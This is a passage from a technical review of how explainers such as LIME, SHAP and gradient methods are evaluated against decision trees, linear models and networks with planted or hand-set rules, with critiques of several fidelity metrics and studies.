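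Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025) propose a replacement in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*. Their scores start from the smallest changes to an input that would change its output, and credit a feature for the changes that fixing its value would prevent. In the made-up tree, changing x1 is enough to change the output and changing x2 is not, so x1 gets all the credit. Computing the scores can take a very long time in general, but for a decision tree the time grows only polynomially with the number of paths. Researchers could therefore use them as another reference for a direct test.

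These constructed trees are rare cases by design, and TreeSHAP's average precision of 0.99 on the 14 trees suggests that ordinary data seldom produce them. They do show that an explainer can score low in a direct test even when it estimates its own quantity well, because the reference may measure something different. A low score against the decision path is therefore not enough to conclude that the explainer estimated its quantity badly.

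### References that describe the data

A direct test loses its main advantage if its reference doesn't come from the tree itself. Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, tested six explainers, including LIME and three versions of SHAP, on trees with a maximum depth of two and on random forests. They generated 24 datasets with two features, X1 and X2. In half, the label depended on both features (it was 1 when exactly one of two conditions held), and in the other half it depended only on X1. They varied the label noise and the correlation between the features.

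They report that surrogate-model methods, such as LIME, gave too much importance to irrelevant features, and that the SHAP methods always favoured one feature over the other. But they derived the correct importances from the rule that generated the labels. Where only X1 mattered, they set the correct importance of X1 to 1 and that of X2 to its correlation with X1, reasoning that X2 then influences the label indirectly.

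On the noise-free datasets of this kind, every tree was 100% accurate, and all the impurity reduction came from X1, even when the correlation was 0.9 or 1. Yet with a correlation of 0.9, the reference gave X2 nearly as much importance as X1, although the tree never used X2. An explainer that gave X2 no importance would have described the tree correctly but received a lower score.

Noise can make a tree rely entirely on a feature that the original rule did not use. When the researchers flipped half of the labels at random, neither feature could predict the labels, but one of the resulting trees got all of its impurity reduction from X2, which was not in the rule. An explainer that named X2 should be scored as correct in a direct test, because it would describe the tree accurately even though it would be wrong about the rule.

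Ayad and colleagues wanted to know how the properties of data affect explanations, so the rule that generated the data was a natural reference. However, comparing explanations with that rule doesn't measure their faithfulness to the tree. The trees were small enough to read, so they could have been used as the reference instead.

### What a pass or a fail is worth

The great strength of a direct test is that the correct answers are indisputable once the researcher has defined "important". The disagreements described here, over how many features to count, how to treat ties and which cases to keep, are all about scoring. Readers could settle them for themselves if researchers published the tree and the raw explanations.

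A bad result is strong evidence against an explainer if it holds under other reasonable definitions and cutoffs. LIME and KernelSHAP are supposed to work for any classifier, including decision trees, so either method has failed at its intended task if it can't find three features in a tree with eight splits. This conclusion doesn't depend on any assumptions about neural networks.

A good result on a tree is weaker evidence than a bad one. Velmurugan and colleagues warn in both of their studies that high fidelity on a simple transparent model doesn't imply high fidelity on a complex one. The search-ranking study supports this concern, since moving from one tree to an ensemble of three lowered the AUC of EXS from 0.70 to 0.58 and its Spearman correlation from 0.30 to 0.12. The two sets of scores aren't strictly comparable, because the reference for the ensemble averages over three deep trees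 and may itself be harder to match. Still, going from one tree to three adds much less complexity than going from a tree to a neural network.

Some researchers use trees for a more modest purpose. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) compared a chatbot with a dashboard for presenting explanations, and chose a decision tree as the underlying model partly so that the explanations could be checked informally against it. This is a sensible precaution that requires no claim about other models.

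*Pando* (2026) generated random decision trees over ten fields, trained language models to make decisions by the trees' rules, and tested whether interpretability methods could find the fields that mattered. In each tree, every path tests the same set of one to four fields, so the reference set is the same for every input, whether it is taken from the path or the whole tree. *Pando* does not claim that the language models contain the trees. The reference set is exact for the tree's rule, but it applies to a language model only as far as the model has learned to follow that rule.

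## Can a tree be used to calibrate tests for opaque models?

Researchers often check an explanation of a neural network by changing the features it named and measuring how far the output moves, but this test may itself be faulty. They can check the test by first running it on explanations of a tree, where the correct answer is known. This does not show which features the network relies on.

### Tuning a test on trees

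Velmurugan and colleagues tried this in their 2021 study. After comparing explanations with decision paths, they used the same six trees to set up a test based on changing features. They then applied the test to XGBoost models, ensembles in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones.

Unlike a word in a review, a value in a table row can't simply be deleted, because the model will fill the gap with some other value. The researchers therefore changed values instead, and had to decide how many features to change and by how much.

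To decide how many features to include, they sorted them into ten bands by score. They compared the top band with the decision path, then the top two bands, and so on, and looked for the cutoff with the best F1. For classification, they settled on the top seven bands for LIME and the top eight for SHAP. For regression, where the tree predicts a number, they used the top nine for both.

To decide how far, they needed the range of values that an explanation treats as equivalent. LIME reports such a range, but SHAP gives only a score. For SHAP, they found the feature's other values that had received a similar score and used the lowest and highest as the ends of the range. They tried different definitions of "similar" to find the one whose ranges came closest to the tree's real thresholds. The best definition was within 10% of the original score for Diabetes, 50% for Adult Income and 100% for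 Breast Cancer. They averaged these and used 50% for all three. Because the best setting varied tenfold across the three trees, there is little reason to expect the average to suit a different kind of model.

The finished test makes ten altered copies $x'$ of an input $x$ and compares the model's outputs $Y$:

$$\text{change}=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{x'}\frac{|Y(x)-Y(x')|}{Y(x)}$$

Explanation-supporting fidelity is 1 minus the change in output when the new values stay inside the range, since the output should hardly change there. When the new values fall just outside the range, the output should change a lot, and explanation-contrary fidelity is the size of that change.

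### Results on the trees and on XGBoost

The last two columns of this table are not in the paper. They subtract the change inside the range from the change outside it, using the unrounded scores:

| Model and dataset | Supporting, LIME | Supporting, SHAP | Contrary, LIME | Contrary, SHAP | Difference, LIME | Difference, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, Diabetes | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
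| Tree, Breast Cancer | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| Tree, Adult Income | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Tree, each of three regression datasets | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| XGBoost, Diabetes | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| XGBoost, Breast Cancer | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| XGBoost, Adult Income | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
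| XGBoost, each of three regression datasets | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The difference matters because a high supporting score means little by itself. An explainer that selected only features the model never uses would score 1 for supporting fidelity and 0 for contrary fidelity, since changing those features could not change the output.

For the classification trees, the difference ranks SHAP first on all three datasets. This agrees with the results at the tuned settings, where SHAP's features matched the decision paths better than LIME's. SHAP's F1 was 0.82 against LIME's 0.74 on Diabetes, and 0.77 against 0.60 on Adult Income. On Breast Cancer the two were nearly level, at about 0.65 and 0.64. The paper prints 0.75 for SHAP on Breast Cancer, but that is impossible given the reported precision of 0.61 and recall of 0.70. The agreement is mildly encouraging, but the researchers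 tuned and checked the test on the same trees, which makes the check too easy.

On the XGBoost models, LIME scores better than SHAP on Diabetes and Breast Cancer. Either SHAP's explanations are worse for these ensembles or the test works less well on them, and we can't tell which from the scores. There is some reason to suspect the test, because the researchers found that as the models became more complex, LIME spread importance over more features and SHAP over fewer. A cutoff chosen on a small tree may therefore select too many or too few features on an ensemble.

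Even a perfect explanation can get a low contrary score. Dana, the borrower with a high x1, a high x3 and a low x4, has an estimated repayment probability of 0.80. If an explainer names only x4, the test moves x4 across its threshold, which lowers the estimate to 0.17 and gives a contrary score of 0.79. If the explainer names all three features on Dana's path, the test changes all three. Her x1 is now low, which leads straight to a leaf with an estimate of 0.91, so the score is only 0.14. Velmurugan and colleagues could have found the highest achievable score by testing the decision path as an explanation, but they tested only LIME and SHAP.

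### Flat regions

On the regression datasets, every supporting fidelity score was exactly 1 and every contrary fidelity score was exactly 0, so the test couldn't distinguish LIME from SHAP, or either of them from an explainer that names unused features. A tree's output stays the same until some feature crosses a threshold, and Velmurugan and colleagues suggest that the changes to the inputs were too small to send any of them to a different leaf.

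Suppose a feature decides a prediction, and its value lies half a standard deviation from the tree's threshold. We add normally distributed noise to this feature. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 on the same scale, the feature crosses the threshold about three times in ten million, so it looks irrelevant even though it decides the prediction. At 0.3 it crosses 5% of the time, and at 1.0 it crosses 31% of the time.

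Gajewski, Karczmarz and colleagues (2024) measured this effect without sampling error in *Accurate Estimation of Feature Importance Faithfulness for Tree Models*. They used the squared prediction gap, the average squared change in output after adding noise to a set of features. A program can calculate this gap exactly for a tree because the probability of reaching each leaf follows from the thresholds. The gap was often 0 when the noise was small.

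They also ranked features by this gap and compared the rankings with SHAP's. On single trees for three datasets, the two methods chose the same top feature for 33% to 50% of inputs with noise of 0.1, and for 42% to 76% with noise of 1.0. The smaller noise picks out features that are close to their thresholds. This isn't exactly a wrong answer, but whether a feature is close to its threshold is a different question from whether the tree used it.

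Flatness is a problem, but it doesn't seem to fully explain the regression scores in the 2021 study. The Diabetes tree has only nine leaves, so its flat regions should be large, yet changing the features moved its output by almost half. The Housing tree has 344 leaves for 354 training cases, yet its output did not move at all. Flatness is an even weaker explanation for the XGBoost regression models, because an ensemble's output changes when any one of its 100 trees reaches a different leaf. A programming fault would also produce scores of exactly 1 and 0, so someone should check the code before drawing conclusions about regression from these figures.

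### Giving the metrics the right answer

The 2021 study tested a metric on imperfect explanations. In *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) instead took the explanation directly from the tree and reasoned that any sound metric must then give it a perfect score.

They trained regression trees on 50,000 artificial images of circles, squares and crosses, using each of the 16,384 pixels as a feature. The target depended on how many of each shape the image contained. For the explanation, they gave each pixel on the decision path a weight based on impurity and every other pixel a weight of zero. They did not prune the trees or limit their depth, and a leaf could contain a single image.

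They then applied four metrics to 2,000 new images:

- Faithfulness Correlation replaces random sets of pixels and correlates the total weight of each set with the drop in output.
- Faithfulness Estimate does the same for one region at a time.
- Region Perturbation replaces regions in order of importance and averages the drop in output along the way.
- Infidelity treats the weights as predictions of how the output will change, and averages the squared errors.

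One experiment used images with a black background, and the other used images with a textured background:

| Metric | Perfect score, according to the study | Black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness Estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region Perturbation | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 6.0 | 86 million |

The best of the four metrics averaged 21% below a perfect score (the paper's abstract says 30%), and the scores varied widely between images. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues concluded that the metrics are "not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios".

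### Inputs unlike the training data

They blame out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike anything in the training data. A block of black pixels looks normal on a black background but strange on a textured one, so they expected lower scores in the second experiment. Three of the four metrics did get much worse. The fourth, Region Perturbation, rose slightly, although the paper says it got much worse too.

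The experiment doesn't fully isolate the cause. If the replacement colour is black, replacing a black pixel changes nothing, while replacing a pixel in a textured area usually changes its value. The second experiment therefore made larger changes to the images as well as stranger ones.

Trees are also less vulnerable to strange inputs than neural networks. If a test replaces a patient's glucose reading with 0, which no living patient has, the diabetes tree treats it like any other reading below 127. A network multiplies the 0 by its weights and may produce an output unlike any it gave in training. A tree can still give odd results when a replacement creates an unrealistic combination of features, such as a pregnant patient recorded as male, because the input may reach a leaf that no real case with those features would reach.

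With opaque models, the explainer that ranks highest in a test can depend on what replaces the deleted inputs. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) describes an experiment in which the ranking of six explanation methods changed with the value used to replace deleted pixels. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes realistic inputs in its definition of faithfulness, requiring that the model has been trained to handle the altered inputs used in the explanation.

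One remedy is to train the model on such inputs. *F-Fidelity* (2024) fine-tunes the model on inputs with random parts hidden, then hides parts in a similar way during the test. The fine-tuned model differs slightly from the original, but the method does not depend on the explainer being tested.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues point out a problem that remains even with realistic replacements. Many classifiers have a category for everything that doesn't fit elsewhere, such as "no tumour". Hiding part of a healthy scan usually leaves the prediction at "no tumour", so the test can't show which part mattered.

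### Was the right answer the right kind of answer?

The 2024 study assumes that a correct explanation must get a perfect score on every metric. But the metrics measure different things, so a correct explanation need not score perfectly on all of them.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, come closest to a reply. They quote the study's conclusion and argue that metrics disagree because "faithfulness" leaves open what an explanation claims. They prove the disagreement with a model of four yes-or-no features whose output is 20. Removing the features one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three explanations using infidelity, sufficiency (the drop in output when only the two highest-scoring features remain) and comprehensiveness (the drop when those two are removed):

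| Scores given to the four features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each metric prefers a different explanation, although none of them has made a mistake.

The borrower tree shows how this affects the 2024 study. Switching Dana's features one at a time to the other side of their thresholds lowers the estimated probability by 0.77 for x3 and 0.63 for x4, raises it by 0.11 for x1 and leaves it unchanged for x2. These drops have a correlation of −0.48 with the impurity reductions, which are close to the weights in the study, and 0.92 with Dana's exact Shapley values. Both explanations come from the same tree without error, and every replacement value is realistic. Impurity reductions can't score well here because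 they are never negative, and so can't show that Dana's high x1 counted against repayment.

Region Perturbation has a related problem. It averages the drop in output, so the best possible score depends on how far the output for each image can fall. No explanation can score above 0 on an image whose output is already as low as the tree allows. A score of 0.22 may be poor or close to the maximum, which the study doesn't calculate.

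The infidelity figures seem to result mostly from the units. Infidelity measures the error in using an explanation's weights to predict changes in output, and impurity weights were never meant for that. The labels lie between −11/12 and 11/12, and a regression tree predicts averages of its training labels, so its output can change by at most 11/6. An explanation that gave every pixel a weight of zero would therefore have an infidelity of at most 3.4. The supposedly perfect explanation averaged 6.0 on the black images and 86 million on the textured ones.

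These objections weaken the claim that all four metrics are faulty, but don't show that the metrics work. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues note that Region Perturbation and Faithfulness Estimate had also been found unreliable in earlier checks, which used general requirements for a good metric instead of a tree. A fairer tree experiment would score several readings of the same tree, including exact Shapley values, and report the highest score each metric could give.

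### The metrics since 2024

Researchers have continued to use these metrics. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) chose Faithfulness Estimate because they considered it well suited to tabular data, and applied it to LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation on 32 datasets. They also used Selectivity, which Miró-Nicolau and colleagues had left out because they considered it too similar to Region Perturbation. The software took images as input, so Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues had to reshape each row and treat its features as pixels.

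Feature ablation probably has an unfair advantage in that comparison. It scores a feature by replacing it and measuring the change in output, and Faithfulness Estimate checks the scores the same way. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the same problem in a metric that checks whether the scores add up to the difference between two outputs. Explainers designed to produce such scores pass automatically.

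*Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) uses Faithfulness Correlation and Faithfulness Estimate on images, but it replaces deleted pixels with the average colour of the training images instead of black, and it excludes Infidelity. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) lists all four metrics as ways to measure fidelity and cites the 2024 study as a review of them, although that study advises against relying on these metrics.

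Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2024) are more cautious in *Developing Guidelines for Functionally-Grounded Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence using Tabular Data*. They report that perturbation tests adapted for tables, including their own 2021 test, often give different results when the settings change, so a score may reflect the test more than the explanation.

*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) judges an explanation by whether it identifies the features that best predict the model's outputs, instead of comparing it with a correct answer. It proposes testing this only on realistic inputs. This avoids replacing features with unrealistic values, but it can't distinguish a feature that the model uses from a perfect substitute.

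### What passing or failing on a tree means

As with explainers, failing on a tree counts against a metric that is supposed to work for any model, provided the explanation makes the kind of claim the metric checks and a higher score was possible. Whether the metric would also fail on other models depends on why it failed. A test that makes tiny changes to the input may fail on a tree only because the tree's output is flat between splits, and could still work on a neural network whose output varies smoothly. A test that treats the units of the explanation as part of the model's behaviour would fail on both.

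A metric that gives the correct explanation a low score can also still be useful for comparing explainers. If it gives the correct explanation 0.79 and wrong ones 0.3, it can still pick out the better explainer. The 2024 study scored only correct explanations, so it doesn't show whether this happens. *F-Fidelity* tests for it by degrading an explainer in steps, so that the correct ranking is known in advance, and measuring how well a metric recovers that ranking. The same could be done with a tree by replacing one, two or three features in the reference set with features the tree never uses.

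Passing such a test on a tree would not show that a metric works on a neural network. Changing a feature that a tree never uses has no effect on its output, and most features have no effect on most predictions. In a network, nearly every input has some effect, and many small effects can add up to a large one. The task is therefore easier on the tree, where a metric only has to separate features with some effect from features with none. Velmurugan and colleagues did not try their test on a network, since the XGBoost models they applied it to are also made of trees.

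## Do tests on other models with known reasoning agree with tests on trees?

In direct tests on trees, TreeSHAP usually does slightly better than LIME, and LIME does far better than a greedy method that deletes one word at a time. These results would be more useful if the same explainers also did better on other kinds of model. Researchers can test this on other models whose reasoning they know. These include transparent models, such as linear regressions, and neural networks that researchers have trained to follow a known rule or built by setting every weight by hand.

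The rankings from tests on trees mostly don't hold for other models. Which of LIME and SHAP ranks higher depends on the kind of model, and the greedy method ranks at the bottom on trees but at the top on most opaque models.

### Three ways to read a linear model

A logistic regression multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds up the results. The total is the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of one class divided by the probability of the other. Few models are easier to inspect, yet it can still be unclear which feature matters most. Here is a made-up model of loan repayment, applied to one borrower, with every feature scaled to run from 0 to 1:

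| Feature | Coefficient | Borrower's value | Average value | Coefficient × value | Coefficient × (value − average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Debt | −3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | −2.7 | −1.8 |
| Age | 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

Income ranks first by the size of its coefficient, second by coefficient times value, and last in the final column. The coefficient is how much the total would move if income changed by one unit. Coefficient times value is the amount income contributes to the total. The final column gives the SHAP values for a linear model, which compare this borrower with an average one.

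Velmurugan and colleagues (2023) used the sizes of the coefficients as the correct answer. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* used each coefficient multiplied by its feature's value. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, object to using raw coefficients. They compared contributions to the output, after converting each explainer's scores to the same units. The first two studies therefore scored SHAP against quantities it doesn't estimate. The third didn't, and it is the only one in which SHAP clearly did best.

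### LIME and SHAP change places

Velmurugan and colleagues tested LIME and SHAP on 21 transparent models besides their 14 trees. Averaged over the datasets, the results are:

| Model | Datasets | Precision, LIME | Precision, SHAP | Rank correlation, LIME | Rank correlation, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 14 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| Logistic regression | 7 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
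| Linear regression | 7 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Naive Bayes | 7 | 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.68 |

Comparisons are safe only within a row, because the reference set changes between rows. It is the whole decision path for a tree, but for the other models it contains only features whose weights fall in the top 5% of the range, which may be a single feature.

LIME had higher precision than SHAP on 11 of the 14 linear and logistic models and tied on the other three, partly because the models' coefficients were used as the correct answer. The SHAP columns also combine results from several programs: TreeSHAP for trees, LinearSHAP for linear and logistic regression, and two general-purpose versions for naive Bayes.

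A naive Bayes classifier estimates how common each feature value is within each class, then multiplies these estimates. The researchers attribute LIME's poor results here to the curved relationship between the features and the output, which LIME's linear model can't fit. In their table, LIME's precision is 0.06 on Mushroom, where every feature is categorical, compared with 0.41 on Breast Cancer and 0.64 on Diabetes, where every feature is continuous. Yet they say its precision was generally poorest on Breast Cancer and Diabetes.

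The answer key for naive Bayes is also doubtful. It ranks a feature by the *difference* between its likelihoods in the two classes, but the classifier multiplies likelihoods, so a feature's effect depends on their *ratio*. Suppose one feature has likelihoods of 0.02 and 0.001, and another has 3.0 and 2.0 (densities can exceed 1). The first multiplies the odds by 20 and the second by 1.5, but the second would rank first because its difference is larger.

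*Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* avoids this by using the logarithm of the ratio:

$$\lambda_m=\log\frac{p(x_m\mid c)}{p(x_m\mid \text{not } c)}$$

These terms, plus a constant, add up exactly to the log-odds. The researchers applied each explainer to the log-odds instead of the probability, on 20 datasets. LIME now beat SHAP on naive Bayes, reversing the 2023 result. Its average Spearman correlation was 0.55 against SHAP's 0.40, and it scored higher on 13 of the 20 datasets. The later answer key still puts SHAP at a disadvantage, because SHAP subtracts each term's average and the key does not. The two studies also differ in more than the answer key, so neither result settles which explainer suits naive Bayes.

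Velmurugan and colleagues point out that users of a proprietary model may not know what kind of model it is, and so can't pick an explainer that suits it. The conflict over naive Bayes suggests that knowing the kind of model might not be enough to choose one.

### Why rescaling the data changes the winner

*Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* also tested local permutation importance (LPI), which replaces one feature with values from other rows and averages the change in output. The researchers repeated the test with three ways of scaling the numerical features. These are the average Spearman correlations:

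| Scaling | Logistic: LIME | Logistic: SHAP | Logistic: LPI | Naive Bayes: LIME | Naive Bayes: SHAP | Naive Bayes: LPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| From 0 to 1 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Robust (median and quartiles) | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.63 |

On logistic regression, LPI scores best with the first scaling and SHAP with the other two. On naive Bayes, the scores hardly change with the scaling. The models' accuracy barely depends on the scaling, and the paper does not establish why scaling affects the scores for only one kind of model.

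Whether the tests agree may depend largely on how the reference scores are defined. For logistic regression, the score is coefficient times value, which depends on where zero is. A borrower with an average income gets a score of 0 for income if the average is scaled to 0, but a positive score if the lowest income is scaled to 0. Rescaling therefore changes the reference scores even when every prediction stays the same. For naive Bayes, rescaling a feature multiplies both likelihoods by the same number, which cancels in the ratio, so the reference scores don't change.

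That can't be the whole explanation. When a feature has a mean of 0, its SHAP value in a linear model equals its coefficient times its value. SHAP should therefore score close to 1 on purely numerical data with the first scaling, but it scored 0.83 on Breast Cancer. KernelSHAP's sampling, or the data it averaged over, probably accounts for the rest.

The ranking of explanation methods also depends on the metric. With the first scaling, LIME came first on both kinds of model by Euclidean and cosine similarity, but LPI came first on both by Spearman correlation.

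A tree avoids the scaling problem because each split depends only on whether a value is above a threshold. Rescaling moves the threshold along with the values, so every decision path stays the same.

### Additive models with interactions

Linear models and naive Bayes give each feature its own term. Most opaque models also have interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. Carmichael and Scheirer built models that are sums of terms, some of which involve several features, such as $x_2x_3$ in $F(x)=x_1+x_2x_3$. An explainer that scores features separately gives no score for the pair, so the researchers added its scores for $x_2$ and $x_3$ and compared the sum with the value of $x_2x_3$.

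The researchers generated 2,000 formulas of this kind. They also trained additive models on real data about house prices, reoffending and credit, and a small image network on handwritten digits. They measured error by cosine distance, which is 0 when two sets of scores point in the same direction. For the house-price model with a neural network for each term, SHAP's error was 0.001 and LIME's was 0.182. On the digits, the errors were 0.049 and 0.253. SHAP had the lowest error on every real dataset. On the formulas, all the explainers became less accurate as the researchers added features and interactions.

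SHAP's lead is less informative than it looks. If SHAP fills in unknown features independently, its formula makes the scores of the features in a term add up to that term's value minus its average. Carmichael and Scheirer add the true average back before comparing, so exact SHAP values would score perfectly on all these models, with or without interactions. SHAP's error therefore comes from approximation. Adding up the scores within a term also hides how SHAP divided the credit between $x_2$ and $x_3$, which is the hard part of explaining an interaction.

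LIME's results cast more doubt on extrapolating from simple models. On the credit data, its error was 0.193 for the additive neural network but 0.949 for a generalized additive model, which uses smooth curves instead of networks for its terms. Statisticians usually consider the generalized additive model more readable.

The study also measured external fidelity, which is how closely the sum of an explainer's scores matches the model's output. Across the seven real models, the rank correlation between external fidelity and the faithfulness of the scores ranged from 0.20 to 1.00, so matching the output is an unreliable sign that the scores are right.

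### Planting a rule in an opaque model

Tests on transparent models do not show how explainers behave on opaque ones. To address this, Sippy, Bansal and Weld (2020), in *Data Staining*, planted a rule in the training data. They picked two words at random and gave every review containing both words whichever label was less common among those reviews. A classifier trained on this data should learn that the two words together determine the label. An explainer should then name those words for reviews whose label the rule had changed.

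The experiments used film, phone and book reviews, with five rules planted for each combination of dataset and classifier. LIME and SHAP did better than the greedy method on decision trees, but the greedy method was usually the best or among the best on random forests, boosted trees and neural networks. This is the clearest case of a tree test giving the wrong ranking for opaque models.

The researchers found the result surprising because the greedy method ignores interactions and the planted rule is an interaction. But this interaction is easy for a method that deletes words, because the rule applies only if both words are present, so deleting either one switches it off. A rule that applies if *either* word is present is harder, as in the earlier example of "superb" and "excellent". Sippy and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may suit the greedy method, but that doesn't explain its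 poor results on trees, which had learned the same kind of rule.

Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025), in *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae*, planted more varied rules. They generated random formulas with 3 to 10 true-or-false variables, such as "A and (B or C)", and trained neural networks to compute them from 12 inputs, so at least two inputs were always irrelevant. Their answer key is the degree of responsibility:

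$$r=\frac{1}{k+1}$$

Here $k$ is the smallest number of other variables that must change before changing this variable would flip the output. If changing this variable alone flips the output, $k$ is 0 and the responsibility is 1.

They measured each explainer's divergence from this key, where 0 is a perfect match. For ten-variable formulas that could include "not" and "exclusive or", their own explainer, B-ReX, scored 0.072, Integrated Gradients 0.105, Shapley values 0.269 and KernelSHAP 0.303. Integrated Gradients measures how steeply the output changes with each feature, averaged along a path from a blank input to the real one. B-ReX had an advantage because it estimates responsibility, the same quantity as the key. The gap between Integrated Gradients and the Shapley methods is more informative, since none of these methods is designed to estimate responsibility.

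*Pando* extends the approach to networks with two billion parameters by training language models to follow small decision trees. A second language model received ten decisions from one of the 720 trained models, with or without the output of an interpretability tool, and wrote the rule it inferred. For models not trained to explain themselves, the fields in this rule had an average F1 of 62% with the ten decisions alone. A simple gradient method raised this to 74%, and RelP, a refined gradient method, raised it to 78%. Three other families of tools, which read the network's internal states or trace its circuits, made little difference.

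A statistical analysis in *Pando* suggests why. Whether the rule used a field accounted for 56% of the variation in RelP's scores, but only 2% of the variation in scores from the logit lens, a tool that translates a network's intermediate states into words. The logit lens scores depended mostly on which field was being scored, whether or not the rule used it.

Finding the right features did not guarantee good predictions. For the deepest trees, RelP raised F1 from 34% to 57%, but the second model's accuracy in predicting new decisions rose only from 57% to 61%. The second model also had to find the thresholds, which a list of features doesn't supply.

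### Did the model learn the rule?

A researcher who plants a rule in a model has to check that the model follows it, which isn't necessary with a tree. The usual check is whether the model's outputs agree with the rule's. They can agree even when the model follows a different rule, as with the bank that refuses renters when it was supposed to refuse low earners.

Sippy and colleagues kept a model only if it agreed with the planted rule on at least 90% of test reviews containing both words. Average agreement was 95%. A model could still pass by using a third word that often appears with one of the two. The researchers hoped to average out such cases by planting several rules, but that won't work if the errors fall unequally on the explainers, for example because one systematically ranks common words above rare ones.

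As controls, they also planted the same rules in trees and logistic regressions, which can be inspected directly. The two words were always the most important features. So at least in these readable models, when the outputs agreed, the model was also using the right words.

*Pando* required more than 95% accuracy on validation data. The Boolean networks had to be right in every case, and the researchers could test them all because 12 true-or-false inputs allow only 4,096 cases. An explainer that uses only true-or-false inputs can't distinguish such a network from the formula. But Integrated Gradients also uses values between true and false, for which the formula doesn't define how the network should behave.

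### Getting the answer from the network itself

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues' 2026 framework doesn't assume that the model learned the right rule. They trained a model, changed one part of the input at a time, and took the change in the model's output as the correct importance of that part. If the model had learned the wrong rule, these importances would reflect that rule, so their time-series classifier's F1 of only 0.63 doesn't invalidate the test.

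The inputs were artificial, so that removing a part would leave a realistic input. The images were silhouettes of birds, and the training data included birds with missing wings or tails. The time series traced the outlines of the same birds. The tabular data had three features, and the intervention lowered one of them by a hundredth of its range. The best explainer changed with the type of data:

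| Data | Highest similarity to the key | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird silhouettes | DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Time series | RISE, 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.01 |
| Tabular | Gradient, 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

The gradient method scored 0.98 because the test compared it with nearly the same calculation. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when a feature changes slightly, and the answer key for tabular data is the change in output after a slight change in a feature. On the silhouettes, LIME had the lowest similarity but the highest area under the curve (0.93), while the gradient method's area was 0.50, no better than chance.

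Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026), in *WOMBAT*, avoided doubt about what a network has learned by setting the weights of 14 graph neural networks by hand instead of training them. Each network detects one chemical motif, a particular arrangement of atoms, in a molecule. The team checked every network on millions of real molecules, including many that resemble the motif without containing it, and found no errors. The answer key is the set of atoms in the motif.

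They built each network with two alternative final steps. One takes the maximum over all atoms, and the other combines them with a smooth version of "or". Both versions detect the same motifs, but the average AUC of some explainers changed drastically:

| Explainer | Maximum | Smooth "or" |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value sampling | 0.987 | 0.989 |
| Saliency (plain gradient) | 0.972 | 0.500 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.971 | 0.999 |
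| SubgraphX | 0.899 | 0.894 |
| PGExplainer | 0.536 | 0.536 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.534 | 0.536 |

With the smooth "or", the output is already at its limit when a motif is present, so a tiny change to an atom has no effect and the plain gradient is zero. Integrated Gradients still works because its path starts from a blank molecule. The researchers then rebuilt one network, adding redundant steps that never change its decisions. Integrated Gradients had been perfect on the original network, but on the new one it ranked every motif atom above the others in only 7.6% of molecules.

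Two networks with identical decisions can get quite different explanations from an explainer that uses gradients. Explainers that use only outputs are much less affected by this. Matuszek and colleagues strongly caution against using their scores to rank explainers, and recommend using the networks to diagnose particular failures.

### When either of two features would do

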